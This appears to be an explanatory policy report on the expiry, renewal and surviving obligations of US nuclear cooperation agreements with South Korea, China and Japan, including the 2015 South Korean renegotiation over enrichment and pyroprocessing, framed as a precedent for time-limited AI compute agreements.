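# Renewing US nuclear cooperation agreements with South Korea, China and Japan, and what it implies for time-limited AI compute agreements

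## What a US nuclear cooperation agreement controls

A nuclear cooperation agreement sets the conditions for civilian nuclear trade between the United States and a foreign government. Officials call it a 123 agreement, after Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which bars American companies from exporting reactors, major reactor parts or reactor fuel to a country without such an agreement. The Department of Energy's *123 Agreements for Peaceful Cooperation* lists 26 agreements, covering 50 countries, Taiwan and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use.

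Most 123 agreements run for a fixed number of years. Those with South Korea, China and Japan reached the end of their terms between 2014 and 2018. Washington and Seoul extended theirs for two years and then rewrote it, Washington and Beijing signed a replacement, and the agreement with Japan stayed in force. How those outcomes came about and what each government got from them can help show whether the United States could let foreign data centers use its advanced AI chips under agreements that also expire.

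### Permission to trade, and the licenses that come after it

In 1946 Congress banned nuclear exports. The ban made sense only while other countries lacked the knowledge, and by 1953 both the Soviet Union and Britain had nuclear weapons. President Eisenhower then reversed the policy, offering other countries the technology if they committed themselves to peaceful use (Nephew 2020, *Reconsidering US Nuclear Cooperation Agreements*). Section 123 made this bargain law in 1954. The original version required fairly little of the buyer and gave Washington no right to approve enrichment or reprocessing, the two processes that can produce weapons material. Congress added that right in 1978, partly because India had detonated a nuclear device four years earlier, and Section 123 now lists nine conditions.

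Only some of the nine conditions matter for South Korea, China and Japan. Under the current text, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, the buyer guarantees that it will not use anything it receives for a nuclear explosive or any other military purpose. It accepts safeguards, meaning accounting and inspection, on everything the United States supplies. It may not pass the material to a third country, enrich it or reprocess it without US approval. Two more conditions apply only to countries other than the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Such a country must keep IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities, whoever the supplier was, and the United States may demand its exports back if the country tests a nuclear device or abandons IAEA safeguards. China is one of the five, so US law does not require either condition for China,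 and the United States has to rely more on China's promise of peaceful use.

A standard 123 agreement takes effect after a review period unless Congress enacts a resolution against it, but it does not itself authorize any exports. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, a Congressional Research Service primer (Kerr and Nikitin 2026), describes such an agreement as a framework that makes cooperation lawful but does not guarantee it. The exporter still needs a license or other specific authorization for each export, and applies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for reactors and fuel. Congress approved China's first agreement in 1985, for example, but prohibited licenses until the president had certified that China would use the exports peacefully, and further sanctions followed the Tiananmen Square crackdown. The two countries could not start to implement the agreement until March 1998.

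Nuclear know-how is controlled separately from reactors and fuel. A company needs authorization from the Secretary of Energy, under rules known as Part 810, to transfer reactor designs or train foreign operators. This doesn't require a 123 agreement, although the Secretary considers whether one exists. The Commerce Department controls exports of goods with both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. Washington can therefore restrict nuclear trade with a country by refusing licenses, even while a 123 agreement is in force. If the agreement ends, reactors and fuel can no longer be exported under it, but transfers of know-how and exports of dual-use goods remain legally possible.

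### Where a civilian program comes close to a weapon

Reactors and bombs use the same materials. Natural uranium contains less than 1 percent uranium-235, the isotope that most readily sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. Most power reactors need fuel with only a few percent, but an enrichment plant can also produce the roughly 90 percent that weapons designers prefer. Enrichment is the first step at which a civilian program could make weapons material, and a country can reach it before it has run a reactor. Under Section 123, the buyer needs US approval even to store uranium enriched above 20 percent or to change its form.

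Inside the reactor, uranium-235 atoms split and give off heat. Some of the uranium-238 that makes up the rest of the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. When operators unload the spent fuel after a few years, it is mostly uranium, with about 1 percent plutonium and a few percent waste products so radioactive that the fuel is deadly to handle without heavy shielding. Nobody can build a bomb from the plutonium while it is in that mixture, and many countries leave it there, storing the spent fuel until they can bury it.

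Reprocessing is the second sensitive step. In a conventional plant, workers chop up the spent fuel, dissolve it in acid and use solvents to extract the uranium and plutonium. The separated plutonium can go into new reactor fuel or into a weapon, and so can enriched uranium. For this reason, *U.S.-ROK Civil Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (Asan Institute, October 2013), a speech on the South Korean negotiations, called enrichment and reprocessing "dual-use" and named them as the main obstacle to a new agreement.

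Before Washington approves the reprocessing of US-supplied material in a plant that was not already running in 1978, the Secretaries of State and Energy must judge that the approval will not significantly increase the risk of proliferation. As Kerr and Nikitin explain, they have to give most weight to "timely warning", meaning whether the United States would learn of a diversion well before the country could turn the material into an explosive. Diversion means moving something supplied for civilian use to a forbidden use or user. Spent fuel in a storage pool allows much more warning than separated plutonium in a vault, because the country would still have to extract the plutonium. Lawmakers also worry about small quantities, so special procedures apply once a country wants to send more than 500 grams of plutonium from reprocessed US-supplied material to someone else.

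### The dispute over pyroprocessing

South Korea has asked for approval of a different kind of reprocessing, called pyroprocessing, which uses molten salt and electric current instead of acid and solvents. Operators first convert the spent fuel from an oxide into a metal. They then lower the metal into the molten salt and run a current through it, so that most of the uranium collects on an electrode. The plutonium comes out afterwards together with other transuranics (elements heavier than uranium), so the process never yields plutonium alone when run as designed.

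South Korean nuclear scientists regard pyroprocessing as proliferation-resistant because of that last fact, according to the Asan Institute speech. A conventional plant produces plutonium that a weapons program could use with little further work. The mixture from a pyroprocessing plant would need more chemical processing first. It also gives off more radiation and heat than pure plutonium, which makes it harder to steal and handle.

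Washington nonetheless classes pyroprocessing as reprocessing. The US government explained its position in the Federal Register's *Proposed Subsequent Arrangement* (2013), when it was preparing to share the technology with South Korea for joint research. It had concluded that pyroprocessing counts as "sensitive nuclear technology", a legal category for non-public information that is important to designing or operating a reprocessing plant, among other things. The definition excluded the early steps, including the conversion from oxide to metal, because nobody can separate transuranics at that stage. The US objection is therefore to the separation of transuranics and has little to do with the use of salt or electricity. The terms limited the shared technology to research and development, and neither country could use it on spent fuel unless both agreed.

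The disagreement is partly about what to compare pyroprocessing with. It leaves a would-be bomb maker with more work to do than a conventional reprocessing plant would. But compared with keeping spent fuel in storage, it removes most of the waste whose radiation protects the plutonium and leaves a much smaller, more plutonium-rich mixture. Heat and radiation are a serious obstacle for a thief, but probably a modest one for a government that already owns shielded facilities and employs the chemists who run them. The timely-warning test is about governments, so the South Korean argument looks weaker on that test than it does against theft.

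Both governments have treated the matter as open, and in 2011 they began a ten-year Joint Fuel Cycle Study. Countryman (2015) told the Senate in *Testimony of Assistant Secretary Thomas M. Countryman on the President's Submission* that the study was examining whether pyroprocessing was feasible, affordable and acceptable on nonproliferation grounds.

### Which material the United States has a say over

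US consent rights cover only the US-obligated nuclear material in a partner country, which includes more than the material shipped from the United States.

Section 123 extends the buyer's guarantees to material "used in or produced through the use of" what the United States supplied. If an American company sells enriched uranium fuel to a South Korean utility, for example, some of the uranium becomes plutonium in the utility's reactor, and that plutonium is US-obligated. South Korea would need US consent to reprocess the spent fuel at home or to send it to a plant in France. If it recovered plutonium, the United States would also have to approve the storage site.

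The rule also covers material used in US-exported equipment. If the utility buys fuel from a supplier in another country but loads it into a reactor that the United States exported under the agreement, that fuel becomes US-obligated too. Only material with no such link, such as foreign fuel in a reactor built without American exports, is outside the US consent right, although IAEA safeguards still apply to it in South Korea or Japan.

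Obligations therefore accumulate. A country that stopped buying American fuel would still hold decades' worth of US-obligated spent fuel, and the statute requires safeguards on that fuel for as long as the country has it, even if the agreement has ended.

### Case-by-case consent, advance consent and a promise to abstain

How much a consent right burdens the partner depends on how the United States uses it. Under case-by-case consent, the partner has to ask each time. Japan did this for a decade, starting in August 1978, when the Department of Energy notified Congress of a Japanese request to send spent fuel to Britain for reprocessing. Similar requests followed until 1988. Each approval took the form of a "subsequent arrangement", an add-on to the main agreement. The Secretary of Energy has to publish a finding that the arrangement will not harm US security and, for reprocessing, report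 the reasons to two congressional committees and then wait. The United States can refuse each time, so a partner that has paid for a plant or a reprocessing contract cannot be sure it will be allowed to use it the next year.

Advance consent removes most of that uncertainty. The United States approves a whole class of future activities once, and the partner need not ask again. Japan's 1988 agreement gave it 30 years of advance consent for activities including shipping spent fuel to Europe for reprocessing. A partner can have advance consent for one activity and not for another. South Korea's 2015 agreement allows it to send US-origin material to about forty countries without separate approval (Park 2025). A minute to the agreement, quoted in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United States grants advance consents rights to Korea for overseas reprocessing* (2015), also lets it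 ship spent fuel to France and Britain for reprocessing. The Arms Control Association points out that the consent does not cover enrichment or pyroprocessing, the two activities Seoul most wanted included. Advance consent also shifts the burden of acting from the partner to Washington, which, to stop an activity, would have to withdraw a permission that companies and utilities may have built their plans around.

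A legal promise to forgo enrichment and reprocessing goes further than any consent right. The United Arab Emirates made this promise in 2009. It may not enrich or reprocess material of any origin on its territory, and if it does, the United States may end cooperation and reclaim what it exported. Mexico and Vietnam have made only non-binding political commitments to buy their fuel on the international market, according to the National Academies' *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2023).

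US law does not require such a promise, and former officials differ on how hard to push for one. In *Negotiating Nuclear Security*, Ford writes that his State Department bureau repeatedly asked Saudi Arabia for it and was refused, and that less demanding rival suppliers weaken the US bargaining position. He still thinks the promise is worth having where a partner will give it. Nephew, who also served at the State Department, would relax the demand and rely more on inspections, since a government can break its promise. None of the agreements with South Korea, China and Japan contains this promise, so the argument over these three countries has been about which activities the United States should consent to and how far in advance.

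### The three agreements and their dates

Official sources differ on when South Korea's present agreement ends. Kerr and Nikitin give 24 November 2035, with automatic five-year renewals, while the Department of Energy lists 25 November 2040. Countryman told the Senate that the agreement would run for 20 years with "one automatic five year extension", which would explain the later date. The year of Japan's first agreement comes from Kerr and Nikitin.

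| Partner | First agreement | Agreement that reached its term | What followed | Present end date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1956 | Signed 1972, revised 1974; due to end March 2014 | Two-year extension, then a new agreement in force from 25 November 2015 | November 2035, or November 2040 with the automatic extension |
| China | 1985 | Signed 1985; due to end 2015 | New agreement in force from 29 October 2015 | 29 October 2045 |
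| Japan | 1968 | Signed 1987, in force from 17 July 1988; initial term to 17 July 2018 | The same agreement continued automatically | None; it lasts until either government ends it |

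## How the agreements expire, renew and end

The duration clause in each agreement sets a default outcome if the term runs out and neither government has acted. China's agreement ends, South Korea's continues for another five years, and Japan's continued in 2018 with no new end date.

### What happens if neither government acts

The US agreement with China stays in force for 30 years from 29 October 2015, under Article 14 of the *Agreement Between the United States of America and China* (U.S. Department of State, 2015). It has no extension clause, so cooperation stops on 29 October 2045 unless a new agreement is in force by then. The two governments were in the same position under the 1985 agreement. A few months before it expired, a senator warned at a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing, *The Civil Nuclear Agreement with China* (2015), that existing cooperation "will cease" without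 a new agreement.

The agreement with China can last at most thirty years, and either government can leave earlier, for any reason, with at least one year's written notice.

Article 16 of the agreement signed with Japan in 1987, the *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States of America*, set an initial term of 30 years, after which the agreement continues until one government ends it. Either government can end it with six months' written notice, but notice could not take effect until the 30 years ended in July 2018. Before then, a government could leave only if the other had broken the agreement. Neither government asked to renegotiate in 2018, and the agreement now "remains in force in perpetuity", according to Montgomery's *U.S., Japan Extend Nuclear Agreement*. The automatic renewal removed the end date but also made the agreement much easier to terminate. The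 Japan Times (2018) reported the change as a source of uncertainty for Tokyo, which had built its fuel policy on the agreement.

South Korea's agreement runs for 20 years and then renews automatically for five, but sources differ on whether it renews more than once. Kerr and Nikitin write that the renewals repeat, whereas Countryman described only one to the Senate. Nikitin and Holt (2015), in *U.S.-Republic of Korea Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*, also wrote of "an automatic renewal of five years", and a congressional analyst told the Arms Control Association the same. If the renewals repeat, the agreement continues until someone ends it, much like Japan's. If there is only one, the agreement expires in November 2040 and South Korea will then need a new one, as China will in 2045. A single renewal seems more likely, because Countryman was speaking for the US government, which had negotiated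 the agreement.

Another US agreement, with the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), renews repeatedly. It covers the 27 members of the European Union and ran for an initial 30 years from April 1996. The *Agreement for cooperation in the peaceful uses of nuclear energy* (1996), published in the Official Journal, provides that it then "shall continue in force" for additional periods of five years each. Nobody has to decide to renew it, although a summary on CORDIS, the EU's research information service, uses the phrase "may be extended", which suggests that someone does. A party that wants to leave must give six months' notice before the end of a period. If it misses that deadline, it must wait five years unless the other party breaches the agreement.

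The Euratom agreement's initial 30-year term ended on 12 April 2026, and the agreement has very probably renewed automatically until April 2031. Kerr and Nikitin still list it in September 2026 and report no termination. They give its expiration date as April 2026, but they also give past expiration dates for the agreements with Turkey (2023) and Morocco (2021), which also renew automatically.

Argentina's agreement, by contrast, expires on 16 October 2027 unless both governments agree to extend it. Brazil's has the same kind of clause and expires in September 2029. Both agreements lapse by default, as China's does, but they at least provide for an extension.

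| Partner | First term ends | Default outcome on that date | What it takes to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 29 October 2045 | Agreement ends | A new agreement, which must go to Congress |
| Argentina | 16 October 2027 | Agreement ends | Both governments agree to extend |
| South Korea | November 2035 | Continues for five years | Nothing until November 2040; after that probably a new agreement |
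| Euratom | 12 April 2026 | Continues for five years at a time | Nothing |
| Japan | 17 July 2018 | Continues indefinitely | Nothing |

Either government can end cooperation under any of these clauses, but only some of them let it do so by doing nothing. A government that no longer wants the Chinese agreement in 2045 can let it expire, while one that no longer wants the Japanese agreement has to send written notice and take responsibility for ending it.

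### What stops

When an agreement ends, the US can no longer export new reactors and fuel, but it can still export some smaller items. Under Section 109 of the Atomic Energy Act, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may license exports of some nuclear components without a 123 agreement if the buyer accepts IAEA safeguards on them, promises not to use them for explosives and does not pass them on without US consent. A utility with an American reactor could therefore probably still buy some spare parts.

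Transfers of know-how might slow after an agreement ends. The Secretary of Energy keeps a list of countries to which companies may send certain reactor technology without applying each time, and the department bases that list mainly on which countries have 123 agreements. A country whose agreement had ended could lose its place on the list, and companies would then have to apply for specific authorization.

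A lapse does not shut down a reactor. The utility keeps the fuel it has bought and can order more from another supplier. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Cooperation Agreements and Nonproliferation* (2015) lists pre-revolutionary Iran, Israel, Venezuela and Vietnam among the countries whose agreements ran out. Vietnam has had a new one since 2014.

Exports can also stop while an agreement remains in force. Section 129 of the Act requires the United States to stop nuclear exports to a non-nuclear-weapon state if the president finds that the state has tested a nuclear device or materially violated its IAEA safeguards. Exports to any partner, including China, must also stop if the president finds that the partner has materially violated its 123 agreement or helped a non-nuclear-weapon state acquire nuclear explosives. The president may waive the cutoff on national security grounds,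 and Congress then has 60 days to object.

Under its agreement with China, the United States can suspend or end cooperation if China commits a breach, but it must consult Beijing first. If Japan breaches its agreement, the United States can also demand the return of its exports. Before doing so, it must consult Tokyo and consider the economic effects, and it must pay fair market value for anything it takes back.

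### What continues

When an agreement ends, the partner is still bound by its promises about what it has already received. US law makes safeguards on supplied material and equipment permanent, and the agreements keep many other obligations in force.

Article 14(7), the survival clause in China's agreement, keeps five articles in effect after a termination, an expiration or "any cessation of cooperation hereunder for any reason". These articles cover storage and retransfer, reprocessing and enrichment, physical protection, the ban on explosive and military use, and safeguards. They continue "so long as any material, equipment, or components subject to these Articles remains" in China or under its control. The obligations end only if the items have become practically irrecoverable, or if both governments agree that they are no longer usable. China's promises about reactor designs and other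 technology also continue, but for no longer than some of the hardware remains.

An annex called the Agreed Minute also survives. It lets the United States review facility designs, require records and send its own inspectors if the IAEA stops applying safeguards in China, until the two governments agree that a replacement arrangement with the IAEA meets the need.

The list of provisions that survive the Chinese agreement omits the general duty to consult in Article 11 and Article 13, which lets either government require a yearly report on all the material and equipment covered. After a lapse, the United States could still refuse reprocessing, but it could no longer require a yearly report on the material involved. It would depend more on the IAEA and its own intelligence to locate that material.

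Japan's clause preserves more. Under Article 16(3), most of the operative articles "shall continue in effect to the extent applicable" after a termination, including the right to demand exports back and the procedure for settling disputes. Article 11, which also survives, obliges both governments to make separate arrangements that give the required consents "on a long-term, predictable and reliable basis", and to carry them out in good faith. Japan received its advance consent for reprocessing through such an arrangement, so Tokyo could argue that Washington must honor the consent even after the main agreement has ended. Washington could reply that the consent was part of the cooperation and ended with it. The phrase "to the extent applicable" doesn't settle the matter, and a tribunal could hear the dispute only if both governments agreed.

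If the separate arrangements were suspended, the present agreement would apply to Japan's oldest nuclear material, which came under the 1968 agreement, only as far as the 1968 agreement did. The United States might therefore gain less control over that material than over newer stocks by withdrawing its advance consent. The 2015 agreement with China avoids this problem because it applies in full to everything that was under the 1985 agreement.

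Euratom's negotiators deliberately left some of these questions open. Safeguards, the peaceful-use pledge, physical protection and the rules on retransfer continue automatically after termination. For reprocessing, enrichment and plutonium storage, the two sides must start talks within a month of a termination notice and try to agree on what continues. If they fail, most of the dispute goes to arbitration, and the whole agreement stays in force until they agree or the tribunal rules. So a six-month notice from Washington could take years to take effect. If the tribunal decides that the remaining rights have ended, either side may demand its material and equipment back.

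South Korea's obligations probably survive much as China's do, since the United States signed the two agreements two months apart under the same law. But that law makes only the safeguards permanent. How far the consent rights outlast the agreement with South Korea depends on its wording.

### One delivery of fuel, followed for ten years

Suppose an American company delivers low-enriched uranium fuel to a utility in each of the three countries one year before the agreement there ends. In China, the fuel arrives in October 2044 and the agreement expires in October 2045. In South Korea, the fuel arrives in November 2039 and the agreement lapses in November 2040, because the five-year renewal has run out and the governments have not finished a successor. Japan's agreement has no expiry date, so suppose the fuel arrives in July 2026, one government gives notice in January 2027, and the agreement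 ends in July 2027.

On the day the agreement ends, very little changes at the power station. The utility may use the fuel that is already in the reactor or waiting to be loaded, but the next batch has to come from another country.

Over the following years the reactor turns some of the uranium into plutonium, which is also US-obligated even though it did not exist when the agreement ended. In China, the US consent right covers all the plutonium if the reactor came from the United States. Otherwise it covers plutonium in proportion to the American material used, so if a third of the uranium that produced the plutonium came under the agreement, the right covers a third of the plutonium.

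Inspections continue in all three countries after an agreement ends, but the survival clause matters most in China. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires Japan and South Korea to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material, with or without a 123 agreement. China has no such general duty, so without Article 14(7) it could try to remove the American fuel from inspection once its agreement ended.

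Perhaps five years after the delivery, the utility unloads the spent fuel and its government wants to have it reprocessed. Article 6 of China's agreement already gives consent to reprocessing in principle, but the consent takes effect only once the two governments have agreed on "arrangements and procedures". If they did so before 2045, China can probably go ahead, because Article 6 survives. If they didn't, China must persuade the United States when the two countries no longer have a nuclear agreement. Japan can send the fuel to a reprocessing plant if the advance consent has survived, which depends on the disputed meaning of Article 11. South Korea had permission to ship spent fuel to France and Britain, but it would similarly be unclear whether that permission had outlived the agreement. Either way, South Korea would need US approval to pyroprocess the fuel at home, provided that the US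 consent right had survived.

Suppose that in the eighth year the United States finds that some of the material has gone to a military use. China or Japan would be in breach of a surviving pledge, and South Korea probably would be too. The usual response to a breach is to suspend cooperation, but cooperation would already have ended. The United States could still demand the fuel back from Japan, because Article 12 of that agreement survives, but it has no such right against China. US law requires South Korea to accept a demand for return only if it tests a nuclear device or abandons IAEA safeguards, so a lesser violation might not be enough. Otherwise, the United States would have to rely on measures outside the agreements, such as sanctions or refusing other exports.

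If one of these agreements ended, spent fuel left in a utility's storage pool would still be US-obligated ten years later in China and Japan, and probably in South Korea. It would remain so for as long as it existed in a usable form, which is far longer than any of the three agreements was meant to last.

### When a renewal goes to Congress

Kerr and Nikitin note that if an agreement has no renewal clause, the two governments have to negotiate a new one and the president has to submit it to Congress. The submission includes an assessment of the proliferation risks, which has a classified annex, and the president's written finding that the agreement poses no unreasonable risk to US security. Congress then has two periods, of 30 and 60 days, to consult, hold hearings and vote on whether to block the agreement.

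Both of the 2015 agreements took this route. The president sent the South Korean text to Congress on 16 June, the day after it was signed (Obama, *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Proposed Agreement for Cooperation*, 2015). He had submitted the Chinese one on 21 April, and its review ended on 31 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2015). The nominal 90-day review took 101 calendar days because long recesses do not count. If Congress adjourns its final session before the review is complete, the count starts again in the next Congress. To replace the present Chinese agreement without a gap, a president would have to submit the new one by 31 July 2045, or earlier if Congress took a long break that summer.

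An automatic renewal requires none of this. Congress reviewed Japan's agreement once, before it entered into force in 1988, and by allowing it also accepted the clause that lets it continue indefinitely. When the agreement renewed thirty years later, the law required no new risk assessment, hearing or finding by the president. The same was true of Euratom's agreement in 2026 and will be true of South Korea's in 2035. Argentina's case is less clear. Kerr and Nikitin say a new agreement is required only where the old one has no renewal terms, which suggests that the United States and Argentina could extend theirs, but that does not settle whether Congress would have to review the extension.

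Congress can also act outside the standard procedure. It passed a law in 2014 to extend South Korea's old agreement by two years, and another to approve Norway's 2016 renewal agreement.

The review gives Congress limited power to block an agreement. A resolution of disapproval has to become law, so the president can veto it, and opponents then need two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto. Opponents of the Chinese agreement in 2015 would have needed that majority, as would opponents of Japan's renewal in 2018, who also had no guaranteed hearings or fast-track vote. A fixed expiry mostly ensures that the executive branch has to justify the agreement on a known date, with documents that Congress can examine. Congress can block an agreement without overriding a veto only if the president has exempted it from one of the nine legal conditions, because an exempted agreement needs Congress's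 approval to take effect. No agreement now in force has such an exemption.

The default outcome therefore matters most when nobody makes a decision. Under a fixed expiry, trade stops if negotiators run out of time, even though both governments may have wanted it to continue. Under automatic renewal, if officials are busy with other things, trade continues on terms that no one has reviewed for decades. A drafter has to judge 20 or 30 years in advance which of these mistakes would be worse for the partner in question.

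Of the 26 US agreements in Kerr and Nikitin's table, eleven continue automatically or have no end date, eleven have no renewal terms, and four provide for an extension by agreement or for talks about one. The newer agreements are more likely to expire. South Korea's, signed in June 2015, renews automatically, but none of the six signed since then does. Congressional pressure may be part of the reason. JAEA, Japan's state nuclear research agency, notes in a Japanese-language briefing on US nuclear agreements that agreements of unlimited duration came up as a problem at hearings in 2014.

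Two of those six agreements, with the Philippines and Singapore, address the risk of running out of time by requiring the governments to begin discussing an extension at least two years before the agreements end. They still expire after 30 years.

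## South Korea: from the 2014 expiry date to the 2015 agreement

South Korea's old agreement had no renewal clause, so American exports of reactors and fuel would have had to stop on 19 March 2014. To prevent this, JAEA noted at the time, the two governments needed a new agreement, an amendment or an extension. Washington could hardly keep the old terms for another few decades. They predated the 1978 law, and *What the New U.S.–South Korea Civil Nuclear Cooperation Agreement Means* (Kim and Hibbs, 2015) explains that a successor had to include the conditions Congress added that year.

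Seoul wanted changes as well. The old agreement placed obligations only on South Korea, which had little nuclear expertise when it signed. By the time talks opened in October 2010, South Korea had won a $20 billion contract to build four reactors in the United Arab Emirates, and it was making large reactor components that American manufacturers could no longer produce.

### Seoul's case for enrichment and reprocessing

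The dispute over pyroprocessing began before the negotiations. American and South Korean scientists had started joint research on it in the early 2000s, according to Kim (2014), in *Beyond the Politics of the U.S.–South Korea 123 Agreement*. In 2007 South Korea's science ministry reportedly proposed a joint study, with the expiring agreement in mind. The Bush administration then paused the cooperation because it was worried about proliferation, and the Department of Energy concluded that pyroprocessing was a form of reprocessing. The Obama administration told Seoul the same thing when the negotiations began.

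South Korean negotiators asked for advance consent to pyroprocessing anyway. They later asked for enrichment too, because some people in the government and the nuclear industry thought it was more likely to make money.

South Korea's most urgent argument for pyroprocessing was that its spent-fuel pools would begin to fill up in 2016 (AFP, *S. Korea, US strike new civil nuclear deal*, 2015). Its nuclear scientists said that pyroprocessing would reduce the volume of spent fuel. The 2016 date proved too early. In September 2025 the state-owned reactor operator, KHNP, told the National Assembly that its Kori and Hanbit plants would run out of space by the early 2030s (Orta, *Rethinking the U.S.-South Korea 123 Agreement in a New Strategic Era*, 2026). Pyroprocessing could not have met a 2016 deadline anyway, because the two governments did not expect to finish studying it until 2021.

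Seoul also wanted a secure supply of fuel. South Korea imports almost all its energy, and an enrichment plant would have made its reactors less dependent on foreign suppliers. Assistant Secretary of State Thomas Countryman, who took part in the negotiations, replied to this argument at a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing in October 2015 (*Reviewing the Civil Nuclear Agreement in South Korea*, 2019) that the world had more enrichment capacity than it needed and that countries could buy fuel on the market. That was a fair description of 2015, but a surplus in one year is weak evidence about supply over the decades that a reactor runs.

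The export argument for enrichment was weaker. Supporters said South Korean companies would sell more reactors if they could also supply the fuel, but South Korea had won the Emirati contract without an enrichment plant. Kim notes that other countries have built large nuclear industries without enriching or reprocessing.

The comparison with Japan mattered most politically. The United States had given advance consent to reprocess to both Japan and India, even though India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By 2014 it was also preparing to accept limited enrichment in Iran. Many South Koreans concluded that receiving less than these countries would mean the United States did not trust them. Some argued that formal recognition of a right to enrich and pyroprocess would be enough, even if South Korea never used it.

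### Washington's reasons for refusing

The main US concern was precedent. Kim and Hibbs write that Washington did not expect South Korea to build nuclear weapons, but that consent would make it harder to refuse other countries, including those whose agreements were coming up for renewal. US officials said Japan was different because it had been reprocessing since 1977, before the 1978 law, and did not border North Korea. Japan had also accepted tighter controls in return for US consent. Favoring countries that already have the technology may limit its spread, but it does not answer South Korea's complaint about unequal treatment, since an ally that had refrained from building a plant was worse off than one that had gone ahead.

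North Korea gave the US another reason to oppose enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. In a 1992 joint declaration, the two Koreas promised not to possess facilities for either. North Korea had repeatedly broken that promise, but Orta explains that US officials wanted South Korea to keep it so that the declaration could still be used if the North returned to disarmament talks. If the South had built its own plants, it would have been difficult to demand that the North dismantle similar ones.

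South Korea also had a history of secret nuclear work. In the 1970s President Park Chung-hee explored a weapons program and tried to buy sensitive technology abroad. Washington used the prospect of continued nuclear cooperation to bring South Korea back to peaceful use. In 2004 South Korea admitted to the IAEA that its scientists had separated a small amount of plutonium in the early 1980s and enriched a tiny amount of uranium with lasers in 2000, without declaring either experiment.

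It is hard to tell how much this history influenced the negotiations. Neither Countryman nor the senators mentioned the experiments at the 2015 hearing, and the administration's public statements praised South Korea's nonproliferation record. The experiments would have given officials a reason for caution, but their public arguments were about precedent and the Korean Peninsula.

### Deadlock and a two-year extension

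American officials treated the agreement as a technical instrument with worldwide consequences, while South Korean leaders saw it as a test of the alliance. Before the talks began, Seoul reportedly asked Washington to appoint a senior official with political influence and knowledge of Korea. Washington chose Robert Einhorn, who was a senior political appointee but specialized in nonproliferation.

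Park Geun-hye promised a new agreement during her campaign and took office as president in February 2013. She raised it with a series of American visitors and asked Secretary of State John Kerry for a "creative approach". Her government described its goals as managing spent fuel, securing enriched fuel and making reactor exports more competitive. Unlike her predecessor's government, hers did not name the technologies it wanted. Most South Koreans still understood the goals as a request for enrichment and pyroprocessing. According to Kim, American officials took the goals literally and thought they could meet all three without either technology. This difference in interpretation later left room for a compromise.

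In April 2013, eleven months before the expiry date, the two governments gave up on finishing a new agreement in time and agreed to extend the old one by two years. The dispute was over whether the United States would give advance consent for enrichment, pyroprocessing and changes to the form or content of nuclear material in South Korea, though the governments attributed the delay to "complex technical issues". Congress passed the necessary law, and the State Department announced the extension on 18 March 2014, one day before the old agreement would have expired.

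A lapse in the agreement would have disrupted trade and led to job losses in both countries. American companies were earning about $2 billion from the South Korean reactors in the Emirates, and South Korea was supplying pressure vessels for reactors in the United States. Neither government therefore had much to gain from a lapse, and each knew the other was in a similar position.

The extension kept the old terms, so South Korea still had no advance consent and the United States still lacked an agreement that met the 1978 conditions.

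South Korean scientists could continue some joint research on pyroprocessing while diplomats argued about what the country would be allowed to do with the results, because the 2013 terms for that research were legally independent of the 123 agreement. According to the Federal Register notice, the results might eventually apply to South Korean spent fuel covered by the old agreement.

By October 2013 the likely outcome was visible. Einhorn, who had left the government, set out the two positions in the speech that the Asan Institute published. Seoul wanted advance consent in the new agreement, while Washington wanted to keep the question under review and decide once it knew more about the technology, the market and the proliferation risks. He summed up the American answer as "not now" rather than "no, never". His visit made it widely known in Seoul that South Korea was unlikely to get what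 it had asked for, and some influential South Koreans began looking for an outcome the government could still present as a success.

### From the April 2015 text to entry into force

Negotiators initialed the new text on 22 April 2015, and Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz and Foreign Minister Yun Byung-se signed it in Washington on 15 June. Supporters in the House introduced a resolution of approval in July, but it died in committee, according to LegiScan's *US HJR63* (2015). The agreement did not need Congress's approval, so it still entered into force on 25 November, almost four months before the extension was due to expire.

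Obama's message to Congress resolves the conflict between official sources about how long the agreement lasts. The first term ends in November 2035, and the agreement then renews for "one additional period" of five years, to November 2040, unless either government gives notice at least two years beforehand, by November 2033. The governments must also consult as soon as possible after November 2032 about whether to extend it. The message confirms that the main nonproliferation controls continue after the agreement ends, for as long as the material and equipment they cover remain in usable form under South Korean control.

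South Korea asked for the 20-year term. When senators wondered why it wanted a shorter agreement than the usual 30 years, Countryman said South Korean officials had pointed to the pace of technological change. A congressional analyst gave a more tactical reason in the Arms Control Association's *S. Korea, U.S. Sign Civil Nuclear Pact* (2015). If progress was too slow, he said, the shorter term would let South Korea reopen the disputed questions relatively soon. Both explanations may be right, since a government that expects its position to improve has good reason to prefer to renegotiate sooner.

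### What South Korea may do under the agreement

Press reports on the new terms contradicted one another. AFP reported that the agreement "stopped short" of permission to reprocess. At the Senate hearing, the committee's chairman, Senator Bob Corker, read out a Korea Herald headline that the agreement opened the door to South Korean rights to low enrichment and reprocessing. Part of the confusion came from ambiguous wording. World Nuclear News' *South Korea wins revisions to nuclear treaty with USA* quoted wording that left enrichment possible "in the future through consultations with the United States". This could mean that the United States had agreed to enrichment subject to a formality, or that it had refused but was willing to discuss it.

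The treaty consists of a main text and agreed minutes, which the United Nations' *Certificate of registration* (2025) lists together. Article 11 of the main text allows South Korea to enrich US-obligated uranium only if both governments agree to an arrangement in writing, after consultations in the High-Level Bilateral Commission, a new body of senior officials. Even then, it may enrich only to below 20 percent uranium-235. Corker told the hearing that the agreement gave South Korea the ability to enrich up to that level, but Countryman corrected him, saying that the United States had agreed only to make a decision if South Korea asked for one.

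The agreement approves the first step of pyroprocessing, electroreduction, which converts spent fuel from oxide to metal. It leaves the later steps to a future decision. South Korea may carry out electroreduction only as research at specified facilities. The United States also gave advance consent for South Korean laboratories to examine irradiated fuel and to separate radioisotopes from irradiated low-enriched uranium, but only at listed facilities.

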